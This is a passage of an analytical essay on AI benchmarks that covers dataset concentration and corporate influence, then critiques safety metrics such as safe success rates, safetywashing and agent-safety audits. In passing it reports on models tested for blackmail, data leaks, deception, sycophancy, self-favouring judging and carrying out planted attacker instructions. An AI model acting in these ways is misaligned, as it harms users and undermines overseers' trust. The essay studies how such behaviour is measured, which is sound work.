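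Other counts confirm that dataset use is very uneven. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that as many papers used the top 10% of language datasets as used all the rest. In computer vision, the top 5% were used in as many papers as the other 95%. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car.

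Prestige is one explanation for why research concentrates on a few datasets, but another may be that some datasets are hard to find. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports that researchers struggle to find a driving dataset that suits their problem because details of its sensors, licence and traffic scenarios are scattered over papers, code repositories and project pages. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, 95% of downloads in early 2023 went to the 31% of datasets that had a written description, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). People may document a dataset because it is popular, so this does not show that better descriptions would spread downloads more evenly. Still, the two papers give reason not to attribute the whole pattern to competition for scores.

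The findings on borrowing bear more directly on benchmarks. For each task, Koch and colleagues compared the share of datasets created by the task's own researchers with the share of papers that used datasets created for other tasks. In most tasks, the researchers had created most of the datasets, but most of their papers used imported ones. Researchers might, for instance, create eight of a task's ten datasets but use the two imported ones in 70 of their 100 papers. ImageNet began as a test of recognising and locating objects, and researchers now regularly use it to test programs that generate images.

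Koch suggested to AIhub that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset and still choose a famous one, because reviewers will take the result more seriously. This fits what NLP researchers told Gururaja and colleagues about reviewers, though the counts don't show why researchers chose a dataset. Borrowing a dataset can also be sensible, because a large, carefully labelled collection made for another purpose may be a better test than a small one made for the task, and good datasets can cost millions of dollars.

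About a dozen of the roughly 400 institutions in the study created the datasets that account for at least half of all use, and most of that dozen owed their position to one or two popular datasets. Koch worries that universities and companies, mainly in North America, study problems that matter to them, and that researchers elsewhere take up those problems along with the data. He also told AIhub that the study measures the risk of distorted progress or social harm, and does not show that either has happened. The large effect on what people study is also an inference, though a reasonable one, since a team in Nairobi that tests its program on American photographs may still be working on a problem it chose itself.

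### People and money

The hundred influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied show how far companies have moved into the field. The study gives several figures, which are easy to confuse because each has a different basis.

| Share of the influential papers with | 2008 and 2009 (%) | 2018 and 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| at least one author from a company | 24 | 55 |
| at least one author from a large technology company | 13 | 47 |
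| any tie to a company, through authors or funding | 45 | 79 |

A fourth pair, 21% and 66%, also concerns large technology companies. In the introduction, the figures are shares of the companies connected to the papers, but in the results section, the 66% is a share of the papers, counting ties of either kind. The second reading fits the other figures better.

Companies are more prominent in these papers than in the field as a whole. Birhane and colleagues cite a count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found that the share of papers with a company author rose between 2005 and 2019 from 10% to 35% at NeurIPS and from 10% to 30% at ICML. Of the influential papers from the later period, 81% still had university authors. But 80% of those papers came from the 50 highest-ranked universities, so smaller institutions had little part in the most cited work.

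All these figures stop in 2019, before the most expensive language models were built. Few universities can now afford to train a leading model. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the cost had risen from about $1 million to about $100 million.

Technology companies had reasons to invest in machine learning that did not depend on benchmarks. Google founded its deep learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, a year before the 2012 ImageNet contest. Google and Facebook held vast amounts of data about their users and earned their money by predicting what those users would click on, so they had good reason to want accurate predictions whether or not anyone published a leaderboard. Benchmarks do make it easier to turn money into recognition. If progress means a higher score on a shared test, and larger models score higher, a company can buy more computers and make progress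 that everyone will acknowledge.

Companies may also narrow the range of subjects that researchers study. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos's 2020 analysis of about 110,000 AI papers. The analysis found that work involving companies covered a narrower range of themes than academic work, was more influential, and focused more on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Lotfi and colleagues describe the overall trend both as a focus on narrower themes and as diversity that has "stagnated". The second claim is weaker, because it means that the field did not become more varied even though thousands of people joined it, without implying that it became less varied.

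They also cite Hao and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 41 million papers as confirmation. It studied scientists who use AI tools and found that they publish work with more impact but on a smaller range of topics. That may be a serious problem for science, but it is weak evidence about how benchmarks affect AI researchers.

### Ideas that become useful later

Lotfi and colleagues' main argument concerns work that scores badly now but matters later. They borrow a term from biology, exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and then serves another. Some of the bones in the mammalian middle ear, for instance, once belonged to the jaw. Ideas can be repurposed too. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. But an idea has to survive until someone finds its new use, and they argue that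 when work is judged by a single rule, ideas that do badly by that rule tend to disappear first.

Neural networks are one of Lotfi and colleagues' two main cases. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory for sequences such as speech, in 1997. It gathered citations slowly for about a decade, then became the basis of widely used voice assistants. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the move away from neural networks was reasonable at the time, but consider it misleading in hindsight.

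Koch and Peterson's history makes this case less clear. Support vector machines appealed to researchers partly because they came with mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were slow to train and took repeated attempts and a lot of fiddling to produce a good result. A field that cared mainly about theory might have dropped neural networks even sooner, and the ImageNet benchmark later brought them back.

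The second case is machine translation. Researchers described a neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems, which learn from existing translations which words and phrases correspond, dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues attribute part of the delay to an unfair comparison. The statistical systems had benefited from years of tuning, software and accumulated tricks, and researchers with a new approach had to match all this at the first attempt or publish a system that looked worse. This is a convincing account of how a benchmark can hold back a young method, and it would apply to any field where new methods must beat established ones on the tests those methods were tuned for.

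It is much harder to say how many of the seventeen years were lost because of the benchmarks. In 1997 nobody had the data or the computers to train a neural translation system of the kind that eventually won. Lotfi and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and in the end confirmed its value. A more patient field might have developed it two or three years earlier, or no earlier.

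Some of Lotfi and colleagues' other examples suggest that the field is more willing than they fear to accept papers that don't claim to beat existing methods. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues also trace AlphaFold's design back to work on translation, to show that a protein problem needed linguists in AI. But translation researchers had been competing on scores for decades too, so the example supports having many communities with different problems more than it supports having fewer benchmarks.

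Lotfi and colleagues discuss the objection that the field has been extraordinarily successful, so it is hard to see what has gone wrong. They answer that benchmarks helped researchers select among ideas from earlier work that was measured less, and that neural networks survived two funding collapses because a few people kept working on them. A field can draw on such ideas for a long time without producing new ones. Lotfi and colleagues add that success at building capable systems is poor evidence about how to make systems safe, where researchers have not agreed on what to measure.

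The other objection is that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, and that every example they give did eventually succeed. They concede that nobody can know what a particular lost idea would have achieved, but argue that the narrowing of research can be observed. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential.

The comparison with conservation is weaker than it looks, because a published idea, unlike an extinct species, can be recovered. The delay did not make the Finnish thesis any less useful. But a field can lose the people who know how to make a method work, along with the software and the students to carry it on. Such losses would delay an idea more often than destroy it. Even so, a ten-year delay in a useful medical method, for example, would harm many people.

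The claim that benchmarks delay good ideas is also more testable than either side suggests. Tasks acquired popular benchmarks at different times, so a study could check whether the variety of methods on a task fell after that point, compared with similar tasks that had no benchmark. Conferences could also compare papers rejected mainly for lacking a record score with rejected papers that had one, and see how many of each were influential ten years later. Such a study should begin with all the ideas that scored poorly in a given year, most of which were probably just poor ideas. Starting from a later success such as the LSTM will always make the reviewers of the time seem unable to recognise good work. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that benchmarks delay some good ideas, but there is no basis for saying how many or for how long.

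### Unfairness without a culprit

Branford and Kraft regard the same pattern as an injustice. They rely on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people can together produce systematic harm even when each behaves acceptably. A student who tries to beat a benchmark record, a reviewer who asks for a comparison and a company that advertises its score each do nothing wrong, but together they maintain a system in which well-funded laboratories collect most of the rewards.

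Young distinguished five forms of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking. They see exploitation in the way researchers everywhere contribute small improvements that only a few companies have the computers and customers to turn into money. Marginalisation affects people whose work earns no place on a prominent leaderboard, such as those who build systems for less widely used languages. By powerlessness they mean that even skilled researchers can compete but have little say over what counts as winning. Cultural imperialism means treating one group's standard as neutral. They give the example of a popular test of toxic language that relies on a single automated scoring service. Many researchers have adopted the service's judgements as the definition of toxicity despite its known biases.

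The argument about languages is the most persuasive of these because it includes a mechanism. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English. Collecting and cleaning data costs money, and a developer who pays for data about other parts of the world gains nothing on such a test, so the developer will tend to spend the money elsewhere. This incentive does not alone determine what companies do, since a company with billions of users outside the English-speaking world also has a commercial reason to serve them. But a university group without customers has only the incentive to publish.

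"Exploitation" is harder to accept as a description of the researchers' own situation. Most of them are well paid, publish under their own names and use the large companies' free software and models in return. The word fits the data workers whom Branford and Kraft also mention, who label test cases for low and unstable pay. But their conditions result from how companies buy labour, and would be much the same if they labelled data to train a model that nobody ranked.

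Branford and Kraft also call the injustice avoidable, the philosopher Maeve McKeown's term for cases in which powerful people could change an unfair structure and do not. They reject the reply that some research is simply expensive, because they think the expense seems necessary only under the present narrow idea of progress. This argument is too quick, because a single company that stopped publishing scores would leave its rivals' scores in place and would probably lose sales. The companies could end the race only by acting together. It is fair to call the injustice avoidable where a company could make smaller changes alone, such as publishing results in languages that the usual tests omit.

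### What would have happened anyway

Whether leaderboards are unjust to small laboratories depends partly on why those laboratories fall behind. If they fall behind because good models are expensive to train, getting rid of leaderboards would not help them much.

The history before 2012 is the best evidence that benchmarks alone do not make a field uniform. Researchers had competed on shared tests for twenty-five years without any method staying dominant. According to Koch and Peterson, decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and a more flexible family of Bayesian models in the 2000s, with neural networks competing throughout. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to reviewers and theorists who still cared about values besides performance, and partly to the limited data and computers of the time, which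 kept the methods close in accuracy. The field became uniform when one method far outperformed the others and kept improving as people spent more on it.

Much of that lead came from graphics cards, which suited neural networks better than rival methods. Nvidia made the cards for video games and film effects, not AI, but by 2007 Andrew Ng and his students had shown that the cards could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. A company that wanted better search results or more clicks on its advertisements would have found this out from its own sales figures and gone on to build larger networks.

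Hardware also held other ideas back. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons, like those in the brain, respond only when their inputs change. These networks use much less energy than ordinary ones. Researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but they were never widely adopted, largely because they run poorly on standard computers. A leaderboard that ranked systems by energy use would have made them more attractive, but researchers would still have needed a different kind of chip.

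A second idea from the brain gives a cleaner test, because cost hardly comes into it. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function *f* to the total. In a biological neuron, the branches that receive the signals transform each of them first:

$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) \quad\text{compared with}\quad f\Big(\sum_i w_i\, g(x_i)\Big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *g* is the extra transformation. In many cases a programmer could add it by changing one line of code, yet few have. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that this is because most researchers want networks that work well and do not much care whether they resemble a brain. If the change reliably raised scores, people would surely have adopted it. If its only merit is realism, researchers have ignored it because of what they value, not because of limits on chips or budgets. Benchmarks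 may not be the reason, though, since a company with no interest in them would have ignored the change too.

Language research suggests that the choices of methods and datasets have partly separate causes. Transformers became dominant there first, so its methods are as uniform as those in any part of the field. Yet Koch and colleagues found that concentration on a few datasets grew more slowly in language tasks than elsewhere, and in some versions of their analysis it did not clearly grow at all. Language researchers also create more of their own datasets and borrow fewer.

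Benchmarks probably influence research most where researchers have no product to sell. Companies had the data, chips and customers to make large neural networks worthwhile, and would very likely have built them under any system of academic credit. University researchers are judged on their papers, and reviewers can check a score on a famous dataset in a few seconds. A researcher therefore has reason to use that dataset even when a less familiar one fits the problem better, and to avoid a method that may need five years to match existing scores. Spending those years on a less accurate but more energy-efficient network would require reviewers willing to give credit for energy savings.

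## Safety as a measure of success

Birhane and colleagues list safety first among the things that "success" could mean, and it is the easiest of them to add to an existing benchmark. Researchers can keep the tasks and change one scoring rule, so that a system gets no credit for completing a task unsafely.

### Counting an unsafe success as a failure

Suppose system X completes 90 of 100 tasks, 25 of them unsafely. System Y completes 75, only 3 of them unsafely.

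| | System X | System Y | A system that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| Completed unsafely | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Success rate | **90%** | 75% | 0% |
| Safe success rate | 65% | **72%** | 0% |

The safe success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task without breaking a safety condition. X has the highest ordinary success rate, and Y has the highest safe success rate. The last column shows why counting broken rules is not enough on its own, because a system that does nothing would break none and rank first.

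Both rates are special cases of one formula:

$$\text{value} = \text{safe successes} + v \times \text{unsafe successes}$$

Setting *v* to 1 gives the ordinary success rate, and setting it to 0 gives the safe success rate. X and Y tie when *v* is 7/22, or about 0.32, so X is the better choice only for someone who values an unsafe success at more than about a third of a safe one. That might be reasonable if "unsafe" means bumping a cup. If it means dropping a knife beside a child, *v* should be well below zero, which widens Y's lead.

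*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the safe success rate to test simulated robot arms on 97 tasks. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. If the robot simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, but a conventional benchmark would still record a success because the can reaches the plate. Other tasks check what the arm hits on the way, or whether the object stays in place for five seconds after the robot puts it there.

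Four control systems completed 33.7% of their attempts on average, but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Luo and colleagues built every task to have a direct but unsafe solution, and the results show that the systems usually failed to use the safer one. Because the tasks were built this way, the results don't estimate how often a robot would break things in an ordinary kitchen. Adding a warning about the specific hazard to the instructions didn't help. The systems then completed only 22.0% of attempts, 5.9% safely, and the unsafe share of their successes rose slightly to 73%.

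Unlike in the example of X and Y, the same system, Cosmos3, came first on both measures, with 52.2% and 15.1%. But the do-nothing problem did appear. GR00T, the system that broke the fewest rules about how it left objects, also completed the fewest tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got as far as putting anything down.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, applied the same idea to language models handling emergencies in a simulated cockpit, with tasks such as restarting an engine in flight. A model succeeds only if it achieves every goal without breaking any safety constraint from the aircraft's handbook, and a violation counts even if the model later corrects it. The team kept a task only if a program that does nothing scored zero on it. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a safe success rate of 72.6%.

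In the cockpit, the safety rule hardly affected the scores. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed attempts had completed the task but broken a constraint. Those 20 were about 2% of all completed attempts, compared with 71% for the robots. The models mostly failed by leaving steps out. Yuan and colleagues classify attempts that broke no constraint as safe, even when the model didn't finish. Their totals imply that the model missed a critical goal in at least 240 of these "safe" attempts, which in an engine failure could mean that the engine was still off. Leaving out a step in an emergency can be as dangerous as taking a wrong one, and checking only for forbidden actions doesn't detect omissions.

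The safe success rate also treats all failures alike. A robot that drops the can halfway and smashes a glass scores zero, the same as one that stops and waits. About two thirds of the robots' violations happened in attempts that failed at the task anyway, and 276 of the 296 cockpit attempts with a violation also failed at the task. Both papers therefore report violations separately, and readers need both figures.

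### When accuracy and safety part ways

Many benchmarks use questions instead of tasks, and the equivalent step for them is to grade how dangerous each wrong answer is. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The researchers call choosing one of these options a high-risk error, and they call it dangerous overconfidence when a model makes such an error and mostly repeats the same answer when asked again.

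They tested 34 models with six kinds of help. The table gives averages over all the models.

| What the model had besides the question | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| As much reference text as would fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Text from a single search of a reference site | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
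| Clinicians' notes with one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Clinicians' notes | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Replacing the single search with the multi-step one raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but also increased high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence. A hospital comparing the two by accuracy would therefore have chosen the more dangerous one.

The paper's title makes the divergence sound more general than it is. High-risk errors fall at every step in the table except that one, where they rise by between one and two questions in 200 for an average model. The rise in overconfidence, from 5.7% to 8.0%, is more substantial. The clinicians' notes improved every measure, but the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote them, so no real search could be expected to do as well. Accuracy, like the ranking on an ordinary leaderboard, was a reliable guide only when the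 differences were large.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If models that give more accurate answers mostly give safer ones too, a separate safety score might just measure ability again. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the safety benchmarks of the time. The models it tested are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on its method.

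They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. Then they combined the columns into a single ability score for each model:

$$\text{ability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

*B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*. The weights *w*ⱼ are the ones that spread the models' weighted sums as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so most of the differences between these models came from some being better than others on nearly every test.

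Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

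They call the result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
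| MT-Bench | giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | winning visitors' votes | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting tricks meant to obtain harmful answers | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
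| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench therefore correlated more strongly with general ability than most ability tests do with one another, and Chatbot Arena's correlation was nearly as strong. About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability.

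Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. A company can train a larger model, watch its score rise on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, and announce progress on safety without having worked on safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on one part of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, as a safety metric. The text of the questions in that part contains the answer, and BBQ's makers had included them only as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. Models' scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with their general capabilities.

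Sometimes a better metric can separate safety from ability. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters for safety because users need to know when to distrust an answer. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In its simplest form, it splits into two parts:

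$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence, and *p_c* is how often it is right at that confidence. If a model is right 95% of the time but always gives 85% confidence, its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. A second model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, about four times worse. Comparing models by Brier score therefore mostly rewards accuracy, and the score's correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 95.5%. When Ren and colleagues used the square root of the first term alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

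### What a high correlation means

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures ability instead of a separate safety property. But the same correlation would appear if ability made systems safer. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians more reliably will hit fewer of them. A benchmark that counted collisions would correlate strongly with one that tested vision, and it would still be a good safety benchmark.

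Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They write that if a benchmark does capture a safety property and correlates closely with general ability, more capable models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't imply that the improvement is false. A hospital that replaces a model with a more accurate one and sees fewer high-risk errors has made its patients safer. The company that built the model would mislead people only if it credited the improvement to special work on safety.

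A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. WMDP has a strongly negative correlation, −87.5%, because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so its scores track general ability almost as closely as QuALITY's do. It can't be used for safetywashing, since a more able model gets a lower score. But someone who already knew a model's general ability would learn little more from its WMDP score, unless the developer had deliberately removed the dangerous knowledge.

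The sample was also small, with only 26 models, so a correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%. More capable models tend to come from richer companies, which can spend more on safety training, so some of the correlation may be due to that spending.

A better way to test whether a method improves safety is to apply it to one model and compare the results before and after. Ren and colleagues consider this but doubt that researchers would keep doing it, because they have abandoned similar conventions once a benchmark became popular. That is a reason for reviewers to insist on the comparison. The correlation is a useful warning that a score may rise without any safety work.

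### Later evidence

In the most extensive check since then, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, then asked whether the remaining benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order.

Model rankings from different reasoning tests agreed with one another, and about equally well with rankings from knowledge tests, which suggests that the two labels describe much the same ability. Rankings from safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, and were sometimes nearly unrelated or even opposite. This was true of tests of bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. A model that comes first on one bias benchmark may therefore be mediocre on another.

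Test results sometimes depended more on how a test was built than on what it was supposed to measure. The gender and race versions of one bias test agreed with each other more than two different tests of gender bias did. Tests that use a language model as judge also tended to agree with each other, whatever their subject.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing that the information is missing. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This supports Ren and colleagues' suspicion for the benchmark that matters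 most to public claims.

Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak agreement between bias tests as proof that the tests are bad. Doctors score a newborn on five signs, including pulse and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Bias may similarly be several separate problems under one name. If so, a company that publishes a single bias score has checked for only one of them.

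Some benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. This disagreement was intentional. A chatbot that refuses everything would get full marks on the first kind, and the second kind exists to catch it.

An audit from July 2026 found a similar loophole in tests for agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The headline metric is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

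$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe ones would solve the problem, because a program that always gives the same answer would then score 0.5.

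Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. A model that attempts the task and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the safest by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records and the second worst at resisting instructions planted by an attacker. The AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or attempted them and failed. If it failed, a more capable model that attempted the same tasks would be more dangerous.

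Wang and colleagues also provide some direct evidence on whether more capable models are safer. Models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But among 21 models, those with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. When the team extended the comparison to 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16, which is close to zero. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores often had quite different safety scores. This would fit with safety depending partly on developers' choices, though the number of companies is small.

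The audit also shows how easily small samples mislead. Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. They report that the larger sample did not support their earlier reading. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about safety and ability that relies on a handful of models.

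### Known risks and unequal harms

Even a test that measures its subject well can be about the wrong subject. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from engineering, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 tested only for risks that researchers already understood, using fixed prompts for problems such as stereotypes or known jailbreaks. Just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write a test question about a danger nobody has thought of. But researchers can use more open-ended methods, such as having models generate new tests or watching many agents interact. They can also state which risks a benchmark leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 came with such a statement.

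Severity gets even less attention. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms. Suppose one chatbot fails ten tests out of a hundred by being rude, and another fails two by explaining how to make a nerve agent. The second has the higher pass rate, so it would be rated safer. Birhane's team criticised accuracy scores for weighting all errors equally in this way. Equal weighting matters more in safety scores because harms differ in severity far more than misread digits do.

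Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying failure rates by how often a situation arises and how much damage it does. In one rough illustration, a model reproduces copyrighted text in 0.6% of the relevant tests. They assume that 1% of queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, that a medium-sized service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that the average award is about $31,600. The expected cost is

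$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times 31{,}600 \approx \$14{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

The team acknowledges that any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it makes people state assumptions that a pass rate hides.

Weighting by exposure also changes what a safety score measures. In a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Yet both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. Most of the difference came from the estimate that OpenAI's service has about twenty times as many of these conversations. A health official deciding where to act first needs the total potential harm, but that figure would badly mislead a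 parent choosing a chatbot, who needs the rate of inadequate responses.

### Facts and judgements

All these calculations assume that people can agree on what counts as a failure. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on this assumption. Three chatbots each held 120 simulated conversations. Three language models then read the same conversations and used the same written criteria to judge whether the chatbot had avoided deceiving the user in each one.

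| Chatbot | GPT-5.5 as judge (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge (%) | Grok 4.3 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **82** | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | **97** | **99** |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first, which may reflect the favouritism researchers have previously seen in such judges. But the judges also seem to have applied different standards for deception. Their totals for GPT-5.5's conversations differed by only two points, yet they agreed on only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Claude more often flagged the chatbot for giving in slightly under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual slips. More test conversations wouldn't settle which of these should count as deception.

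Lotfi and colleagues think this is typical of safety. Researchers could measure ability without settling what intelligence is, because what a photograph shows and the rules of Go were already fixed. People dispute and revise the standards for whether a system is safe or aligned with human values, so there is nothing to check a score against until they have deliberated and chosen a standard. If researchers adopt a benchmark before then, they will make progress towards whichever definition happened to catch on first. Lotfi and colleagues make an exception for measures like energy use and speed, which work much as accuracy does.

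Their clearest example is fairness, where reasonable definitions can contradict each other. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag people who will not repay a loan. In each of two groups of 100 people, the program catches 80% of those who will default, and 80% of the people it flags do default. That sounds even-handed. But if 50 people in the first group will default and 20 in the second, the numbers come out like this:

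| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged wrongly | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be refused a loan unfairly. As long as the groups default at different rates and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, because no benchmark can determine it.

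One reply is that some harms are plain facts. Nobody needs a debate to establish that the bottle fell off the coffee can, that an engine failed to restart or that a pedestrian died. When people watched 240 of the robot videos and judged which were unsafe, they agreed closely with Luo and colleagues' automatic checks, which caught 99% of the cases that the viewers considered unsafe.

Measuring safety also requires judgement, but the judgement comes before the test. Luo and colleagues had to decide how hard a robot may touch an object before the contact counts, and chose 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a ten-gram coin. A radiologist decided which wrong answers were dangerous. For the cockpit, the handbooks already contained the judgements. This is encouraging because it means that a field can argue about safety, write down the result and then test against it.

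Measuring ability also takes more judgement than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Paid workers decided what the ImageNet photographs showed, and nearly half of the definitions in Bean and colleagues' review were of disputed concepts. The difference between measuring ability and measuring safety looks more like one of degree. People have to deliberate about which harms to count and how to weigh them, and who should take part is a separate question. Once people have decided, researchers can count many of those harms as reliably as they count correct answers. They can start now with broken objects and medical errors. For deception and fairness, they should publish results under several definitions, as Fogliato and colleagues did with their judges, and treat a ranking as unsettled if it changes with the definition.

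### Using a performance score as a limit

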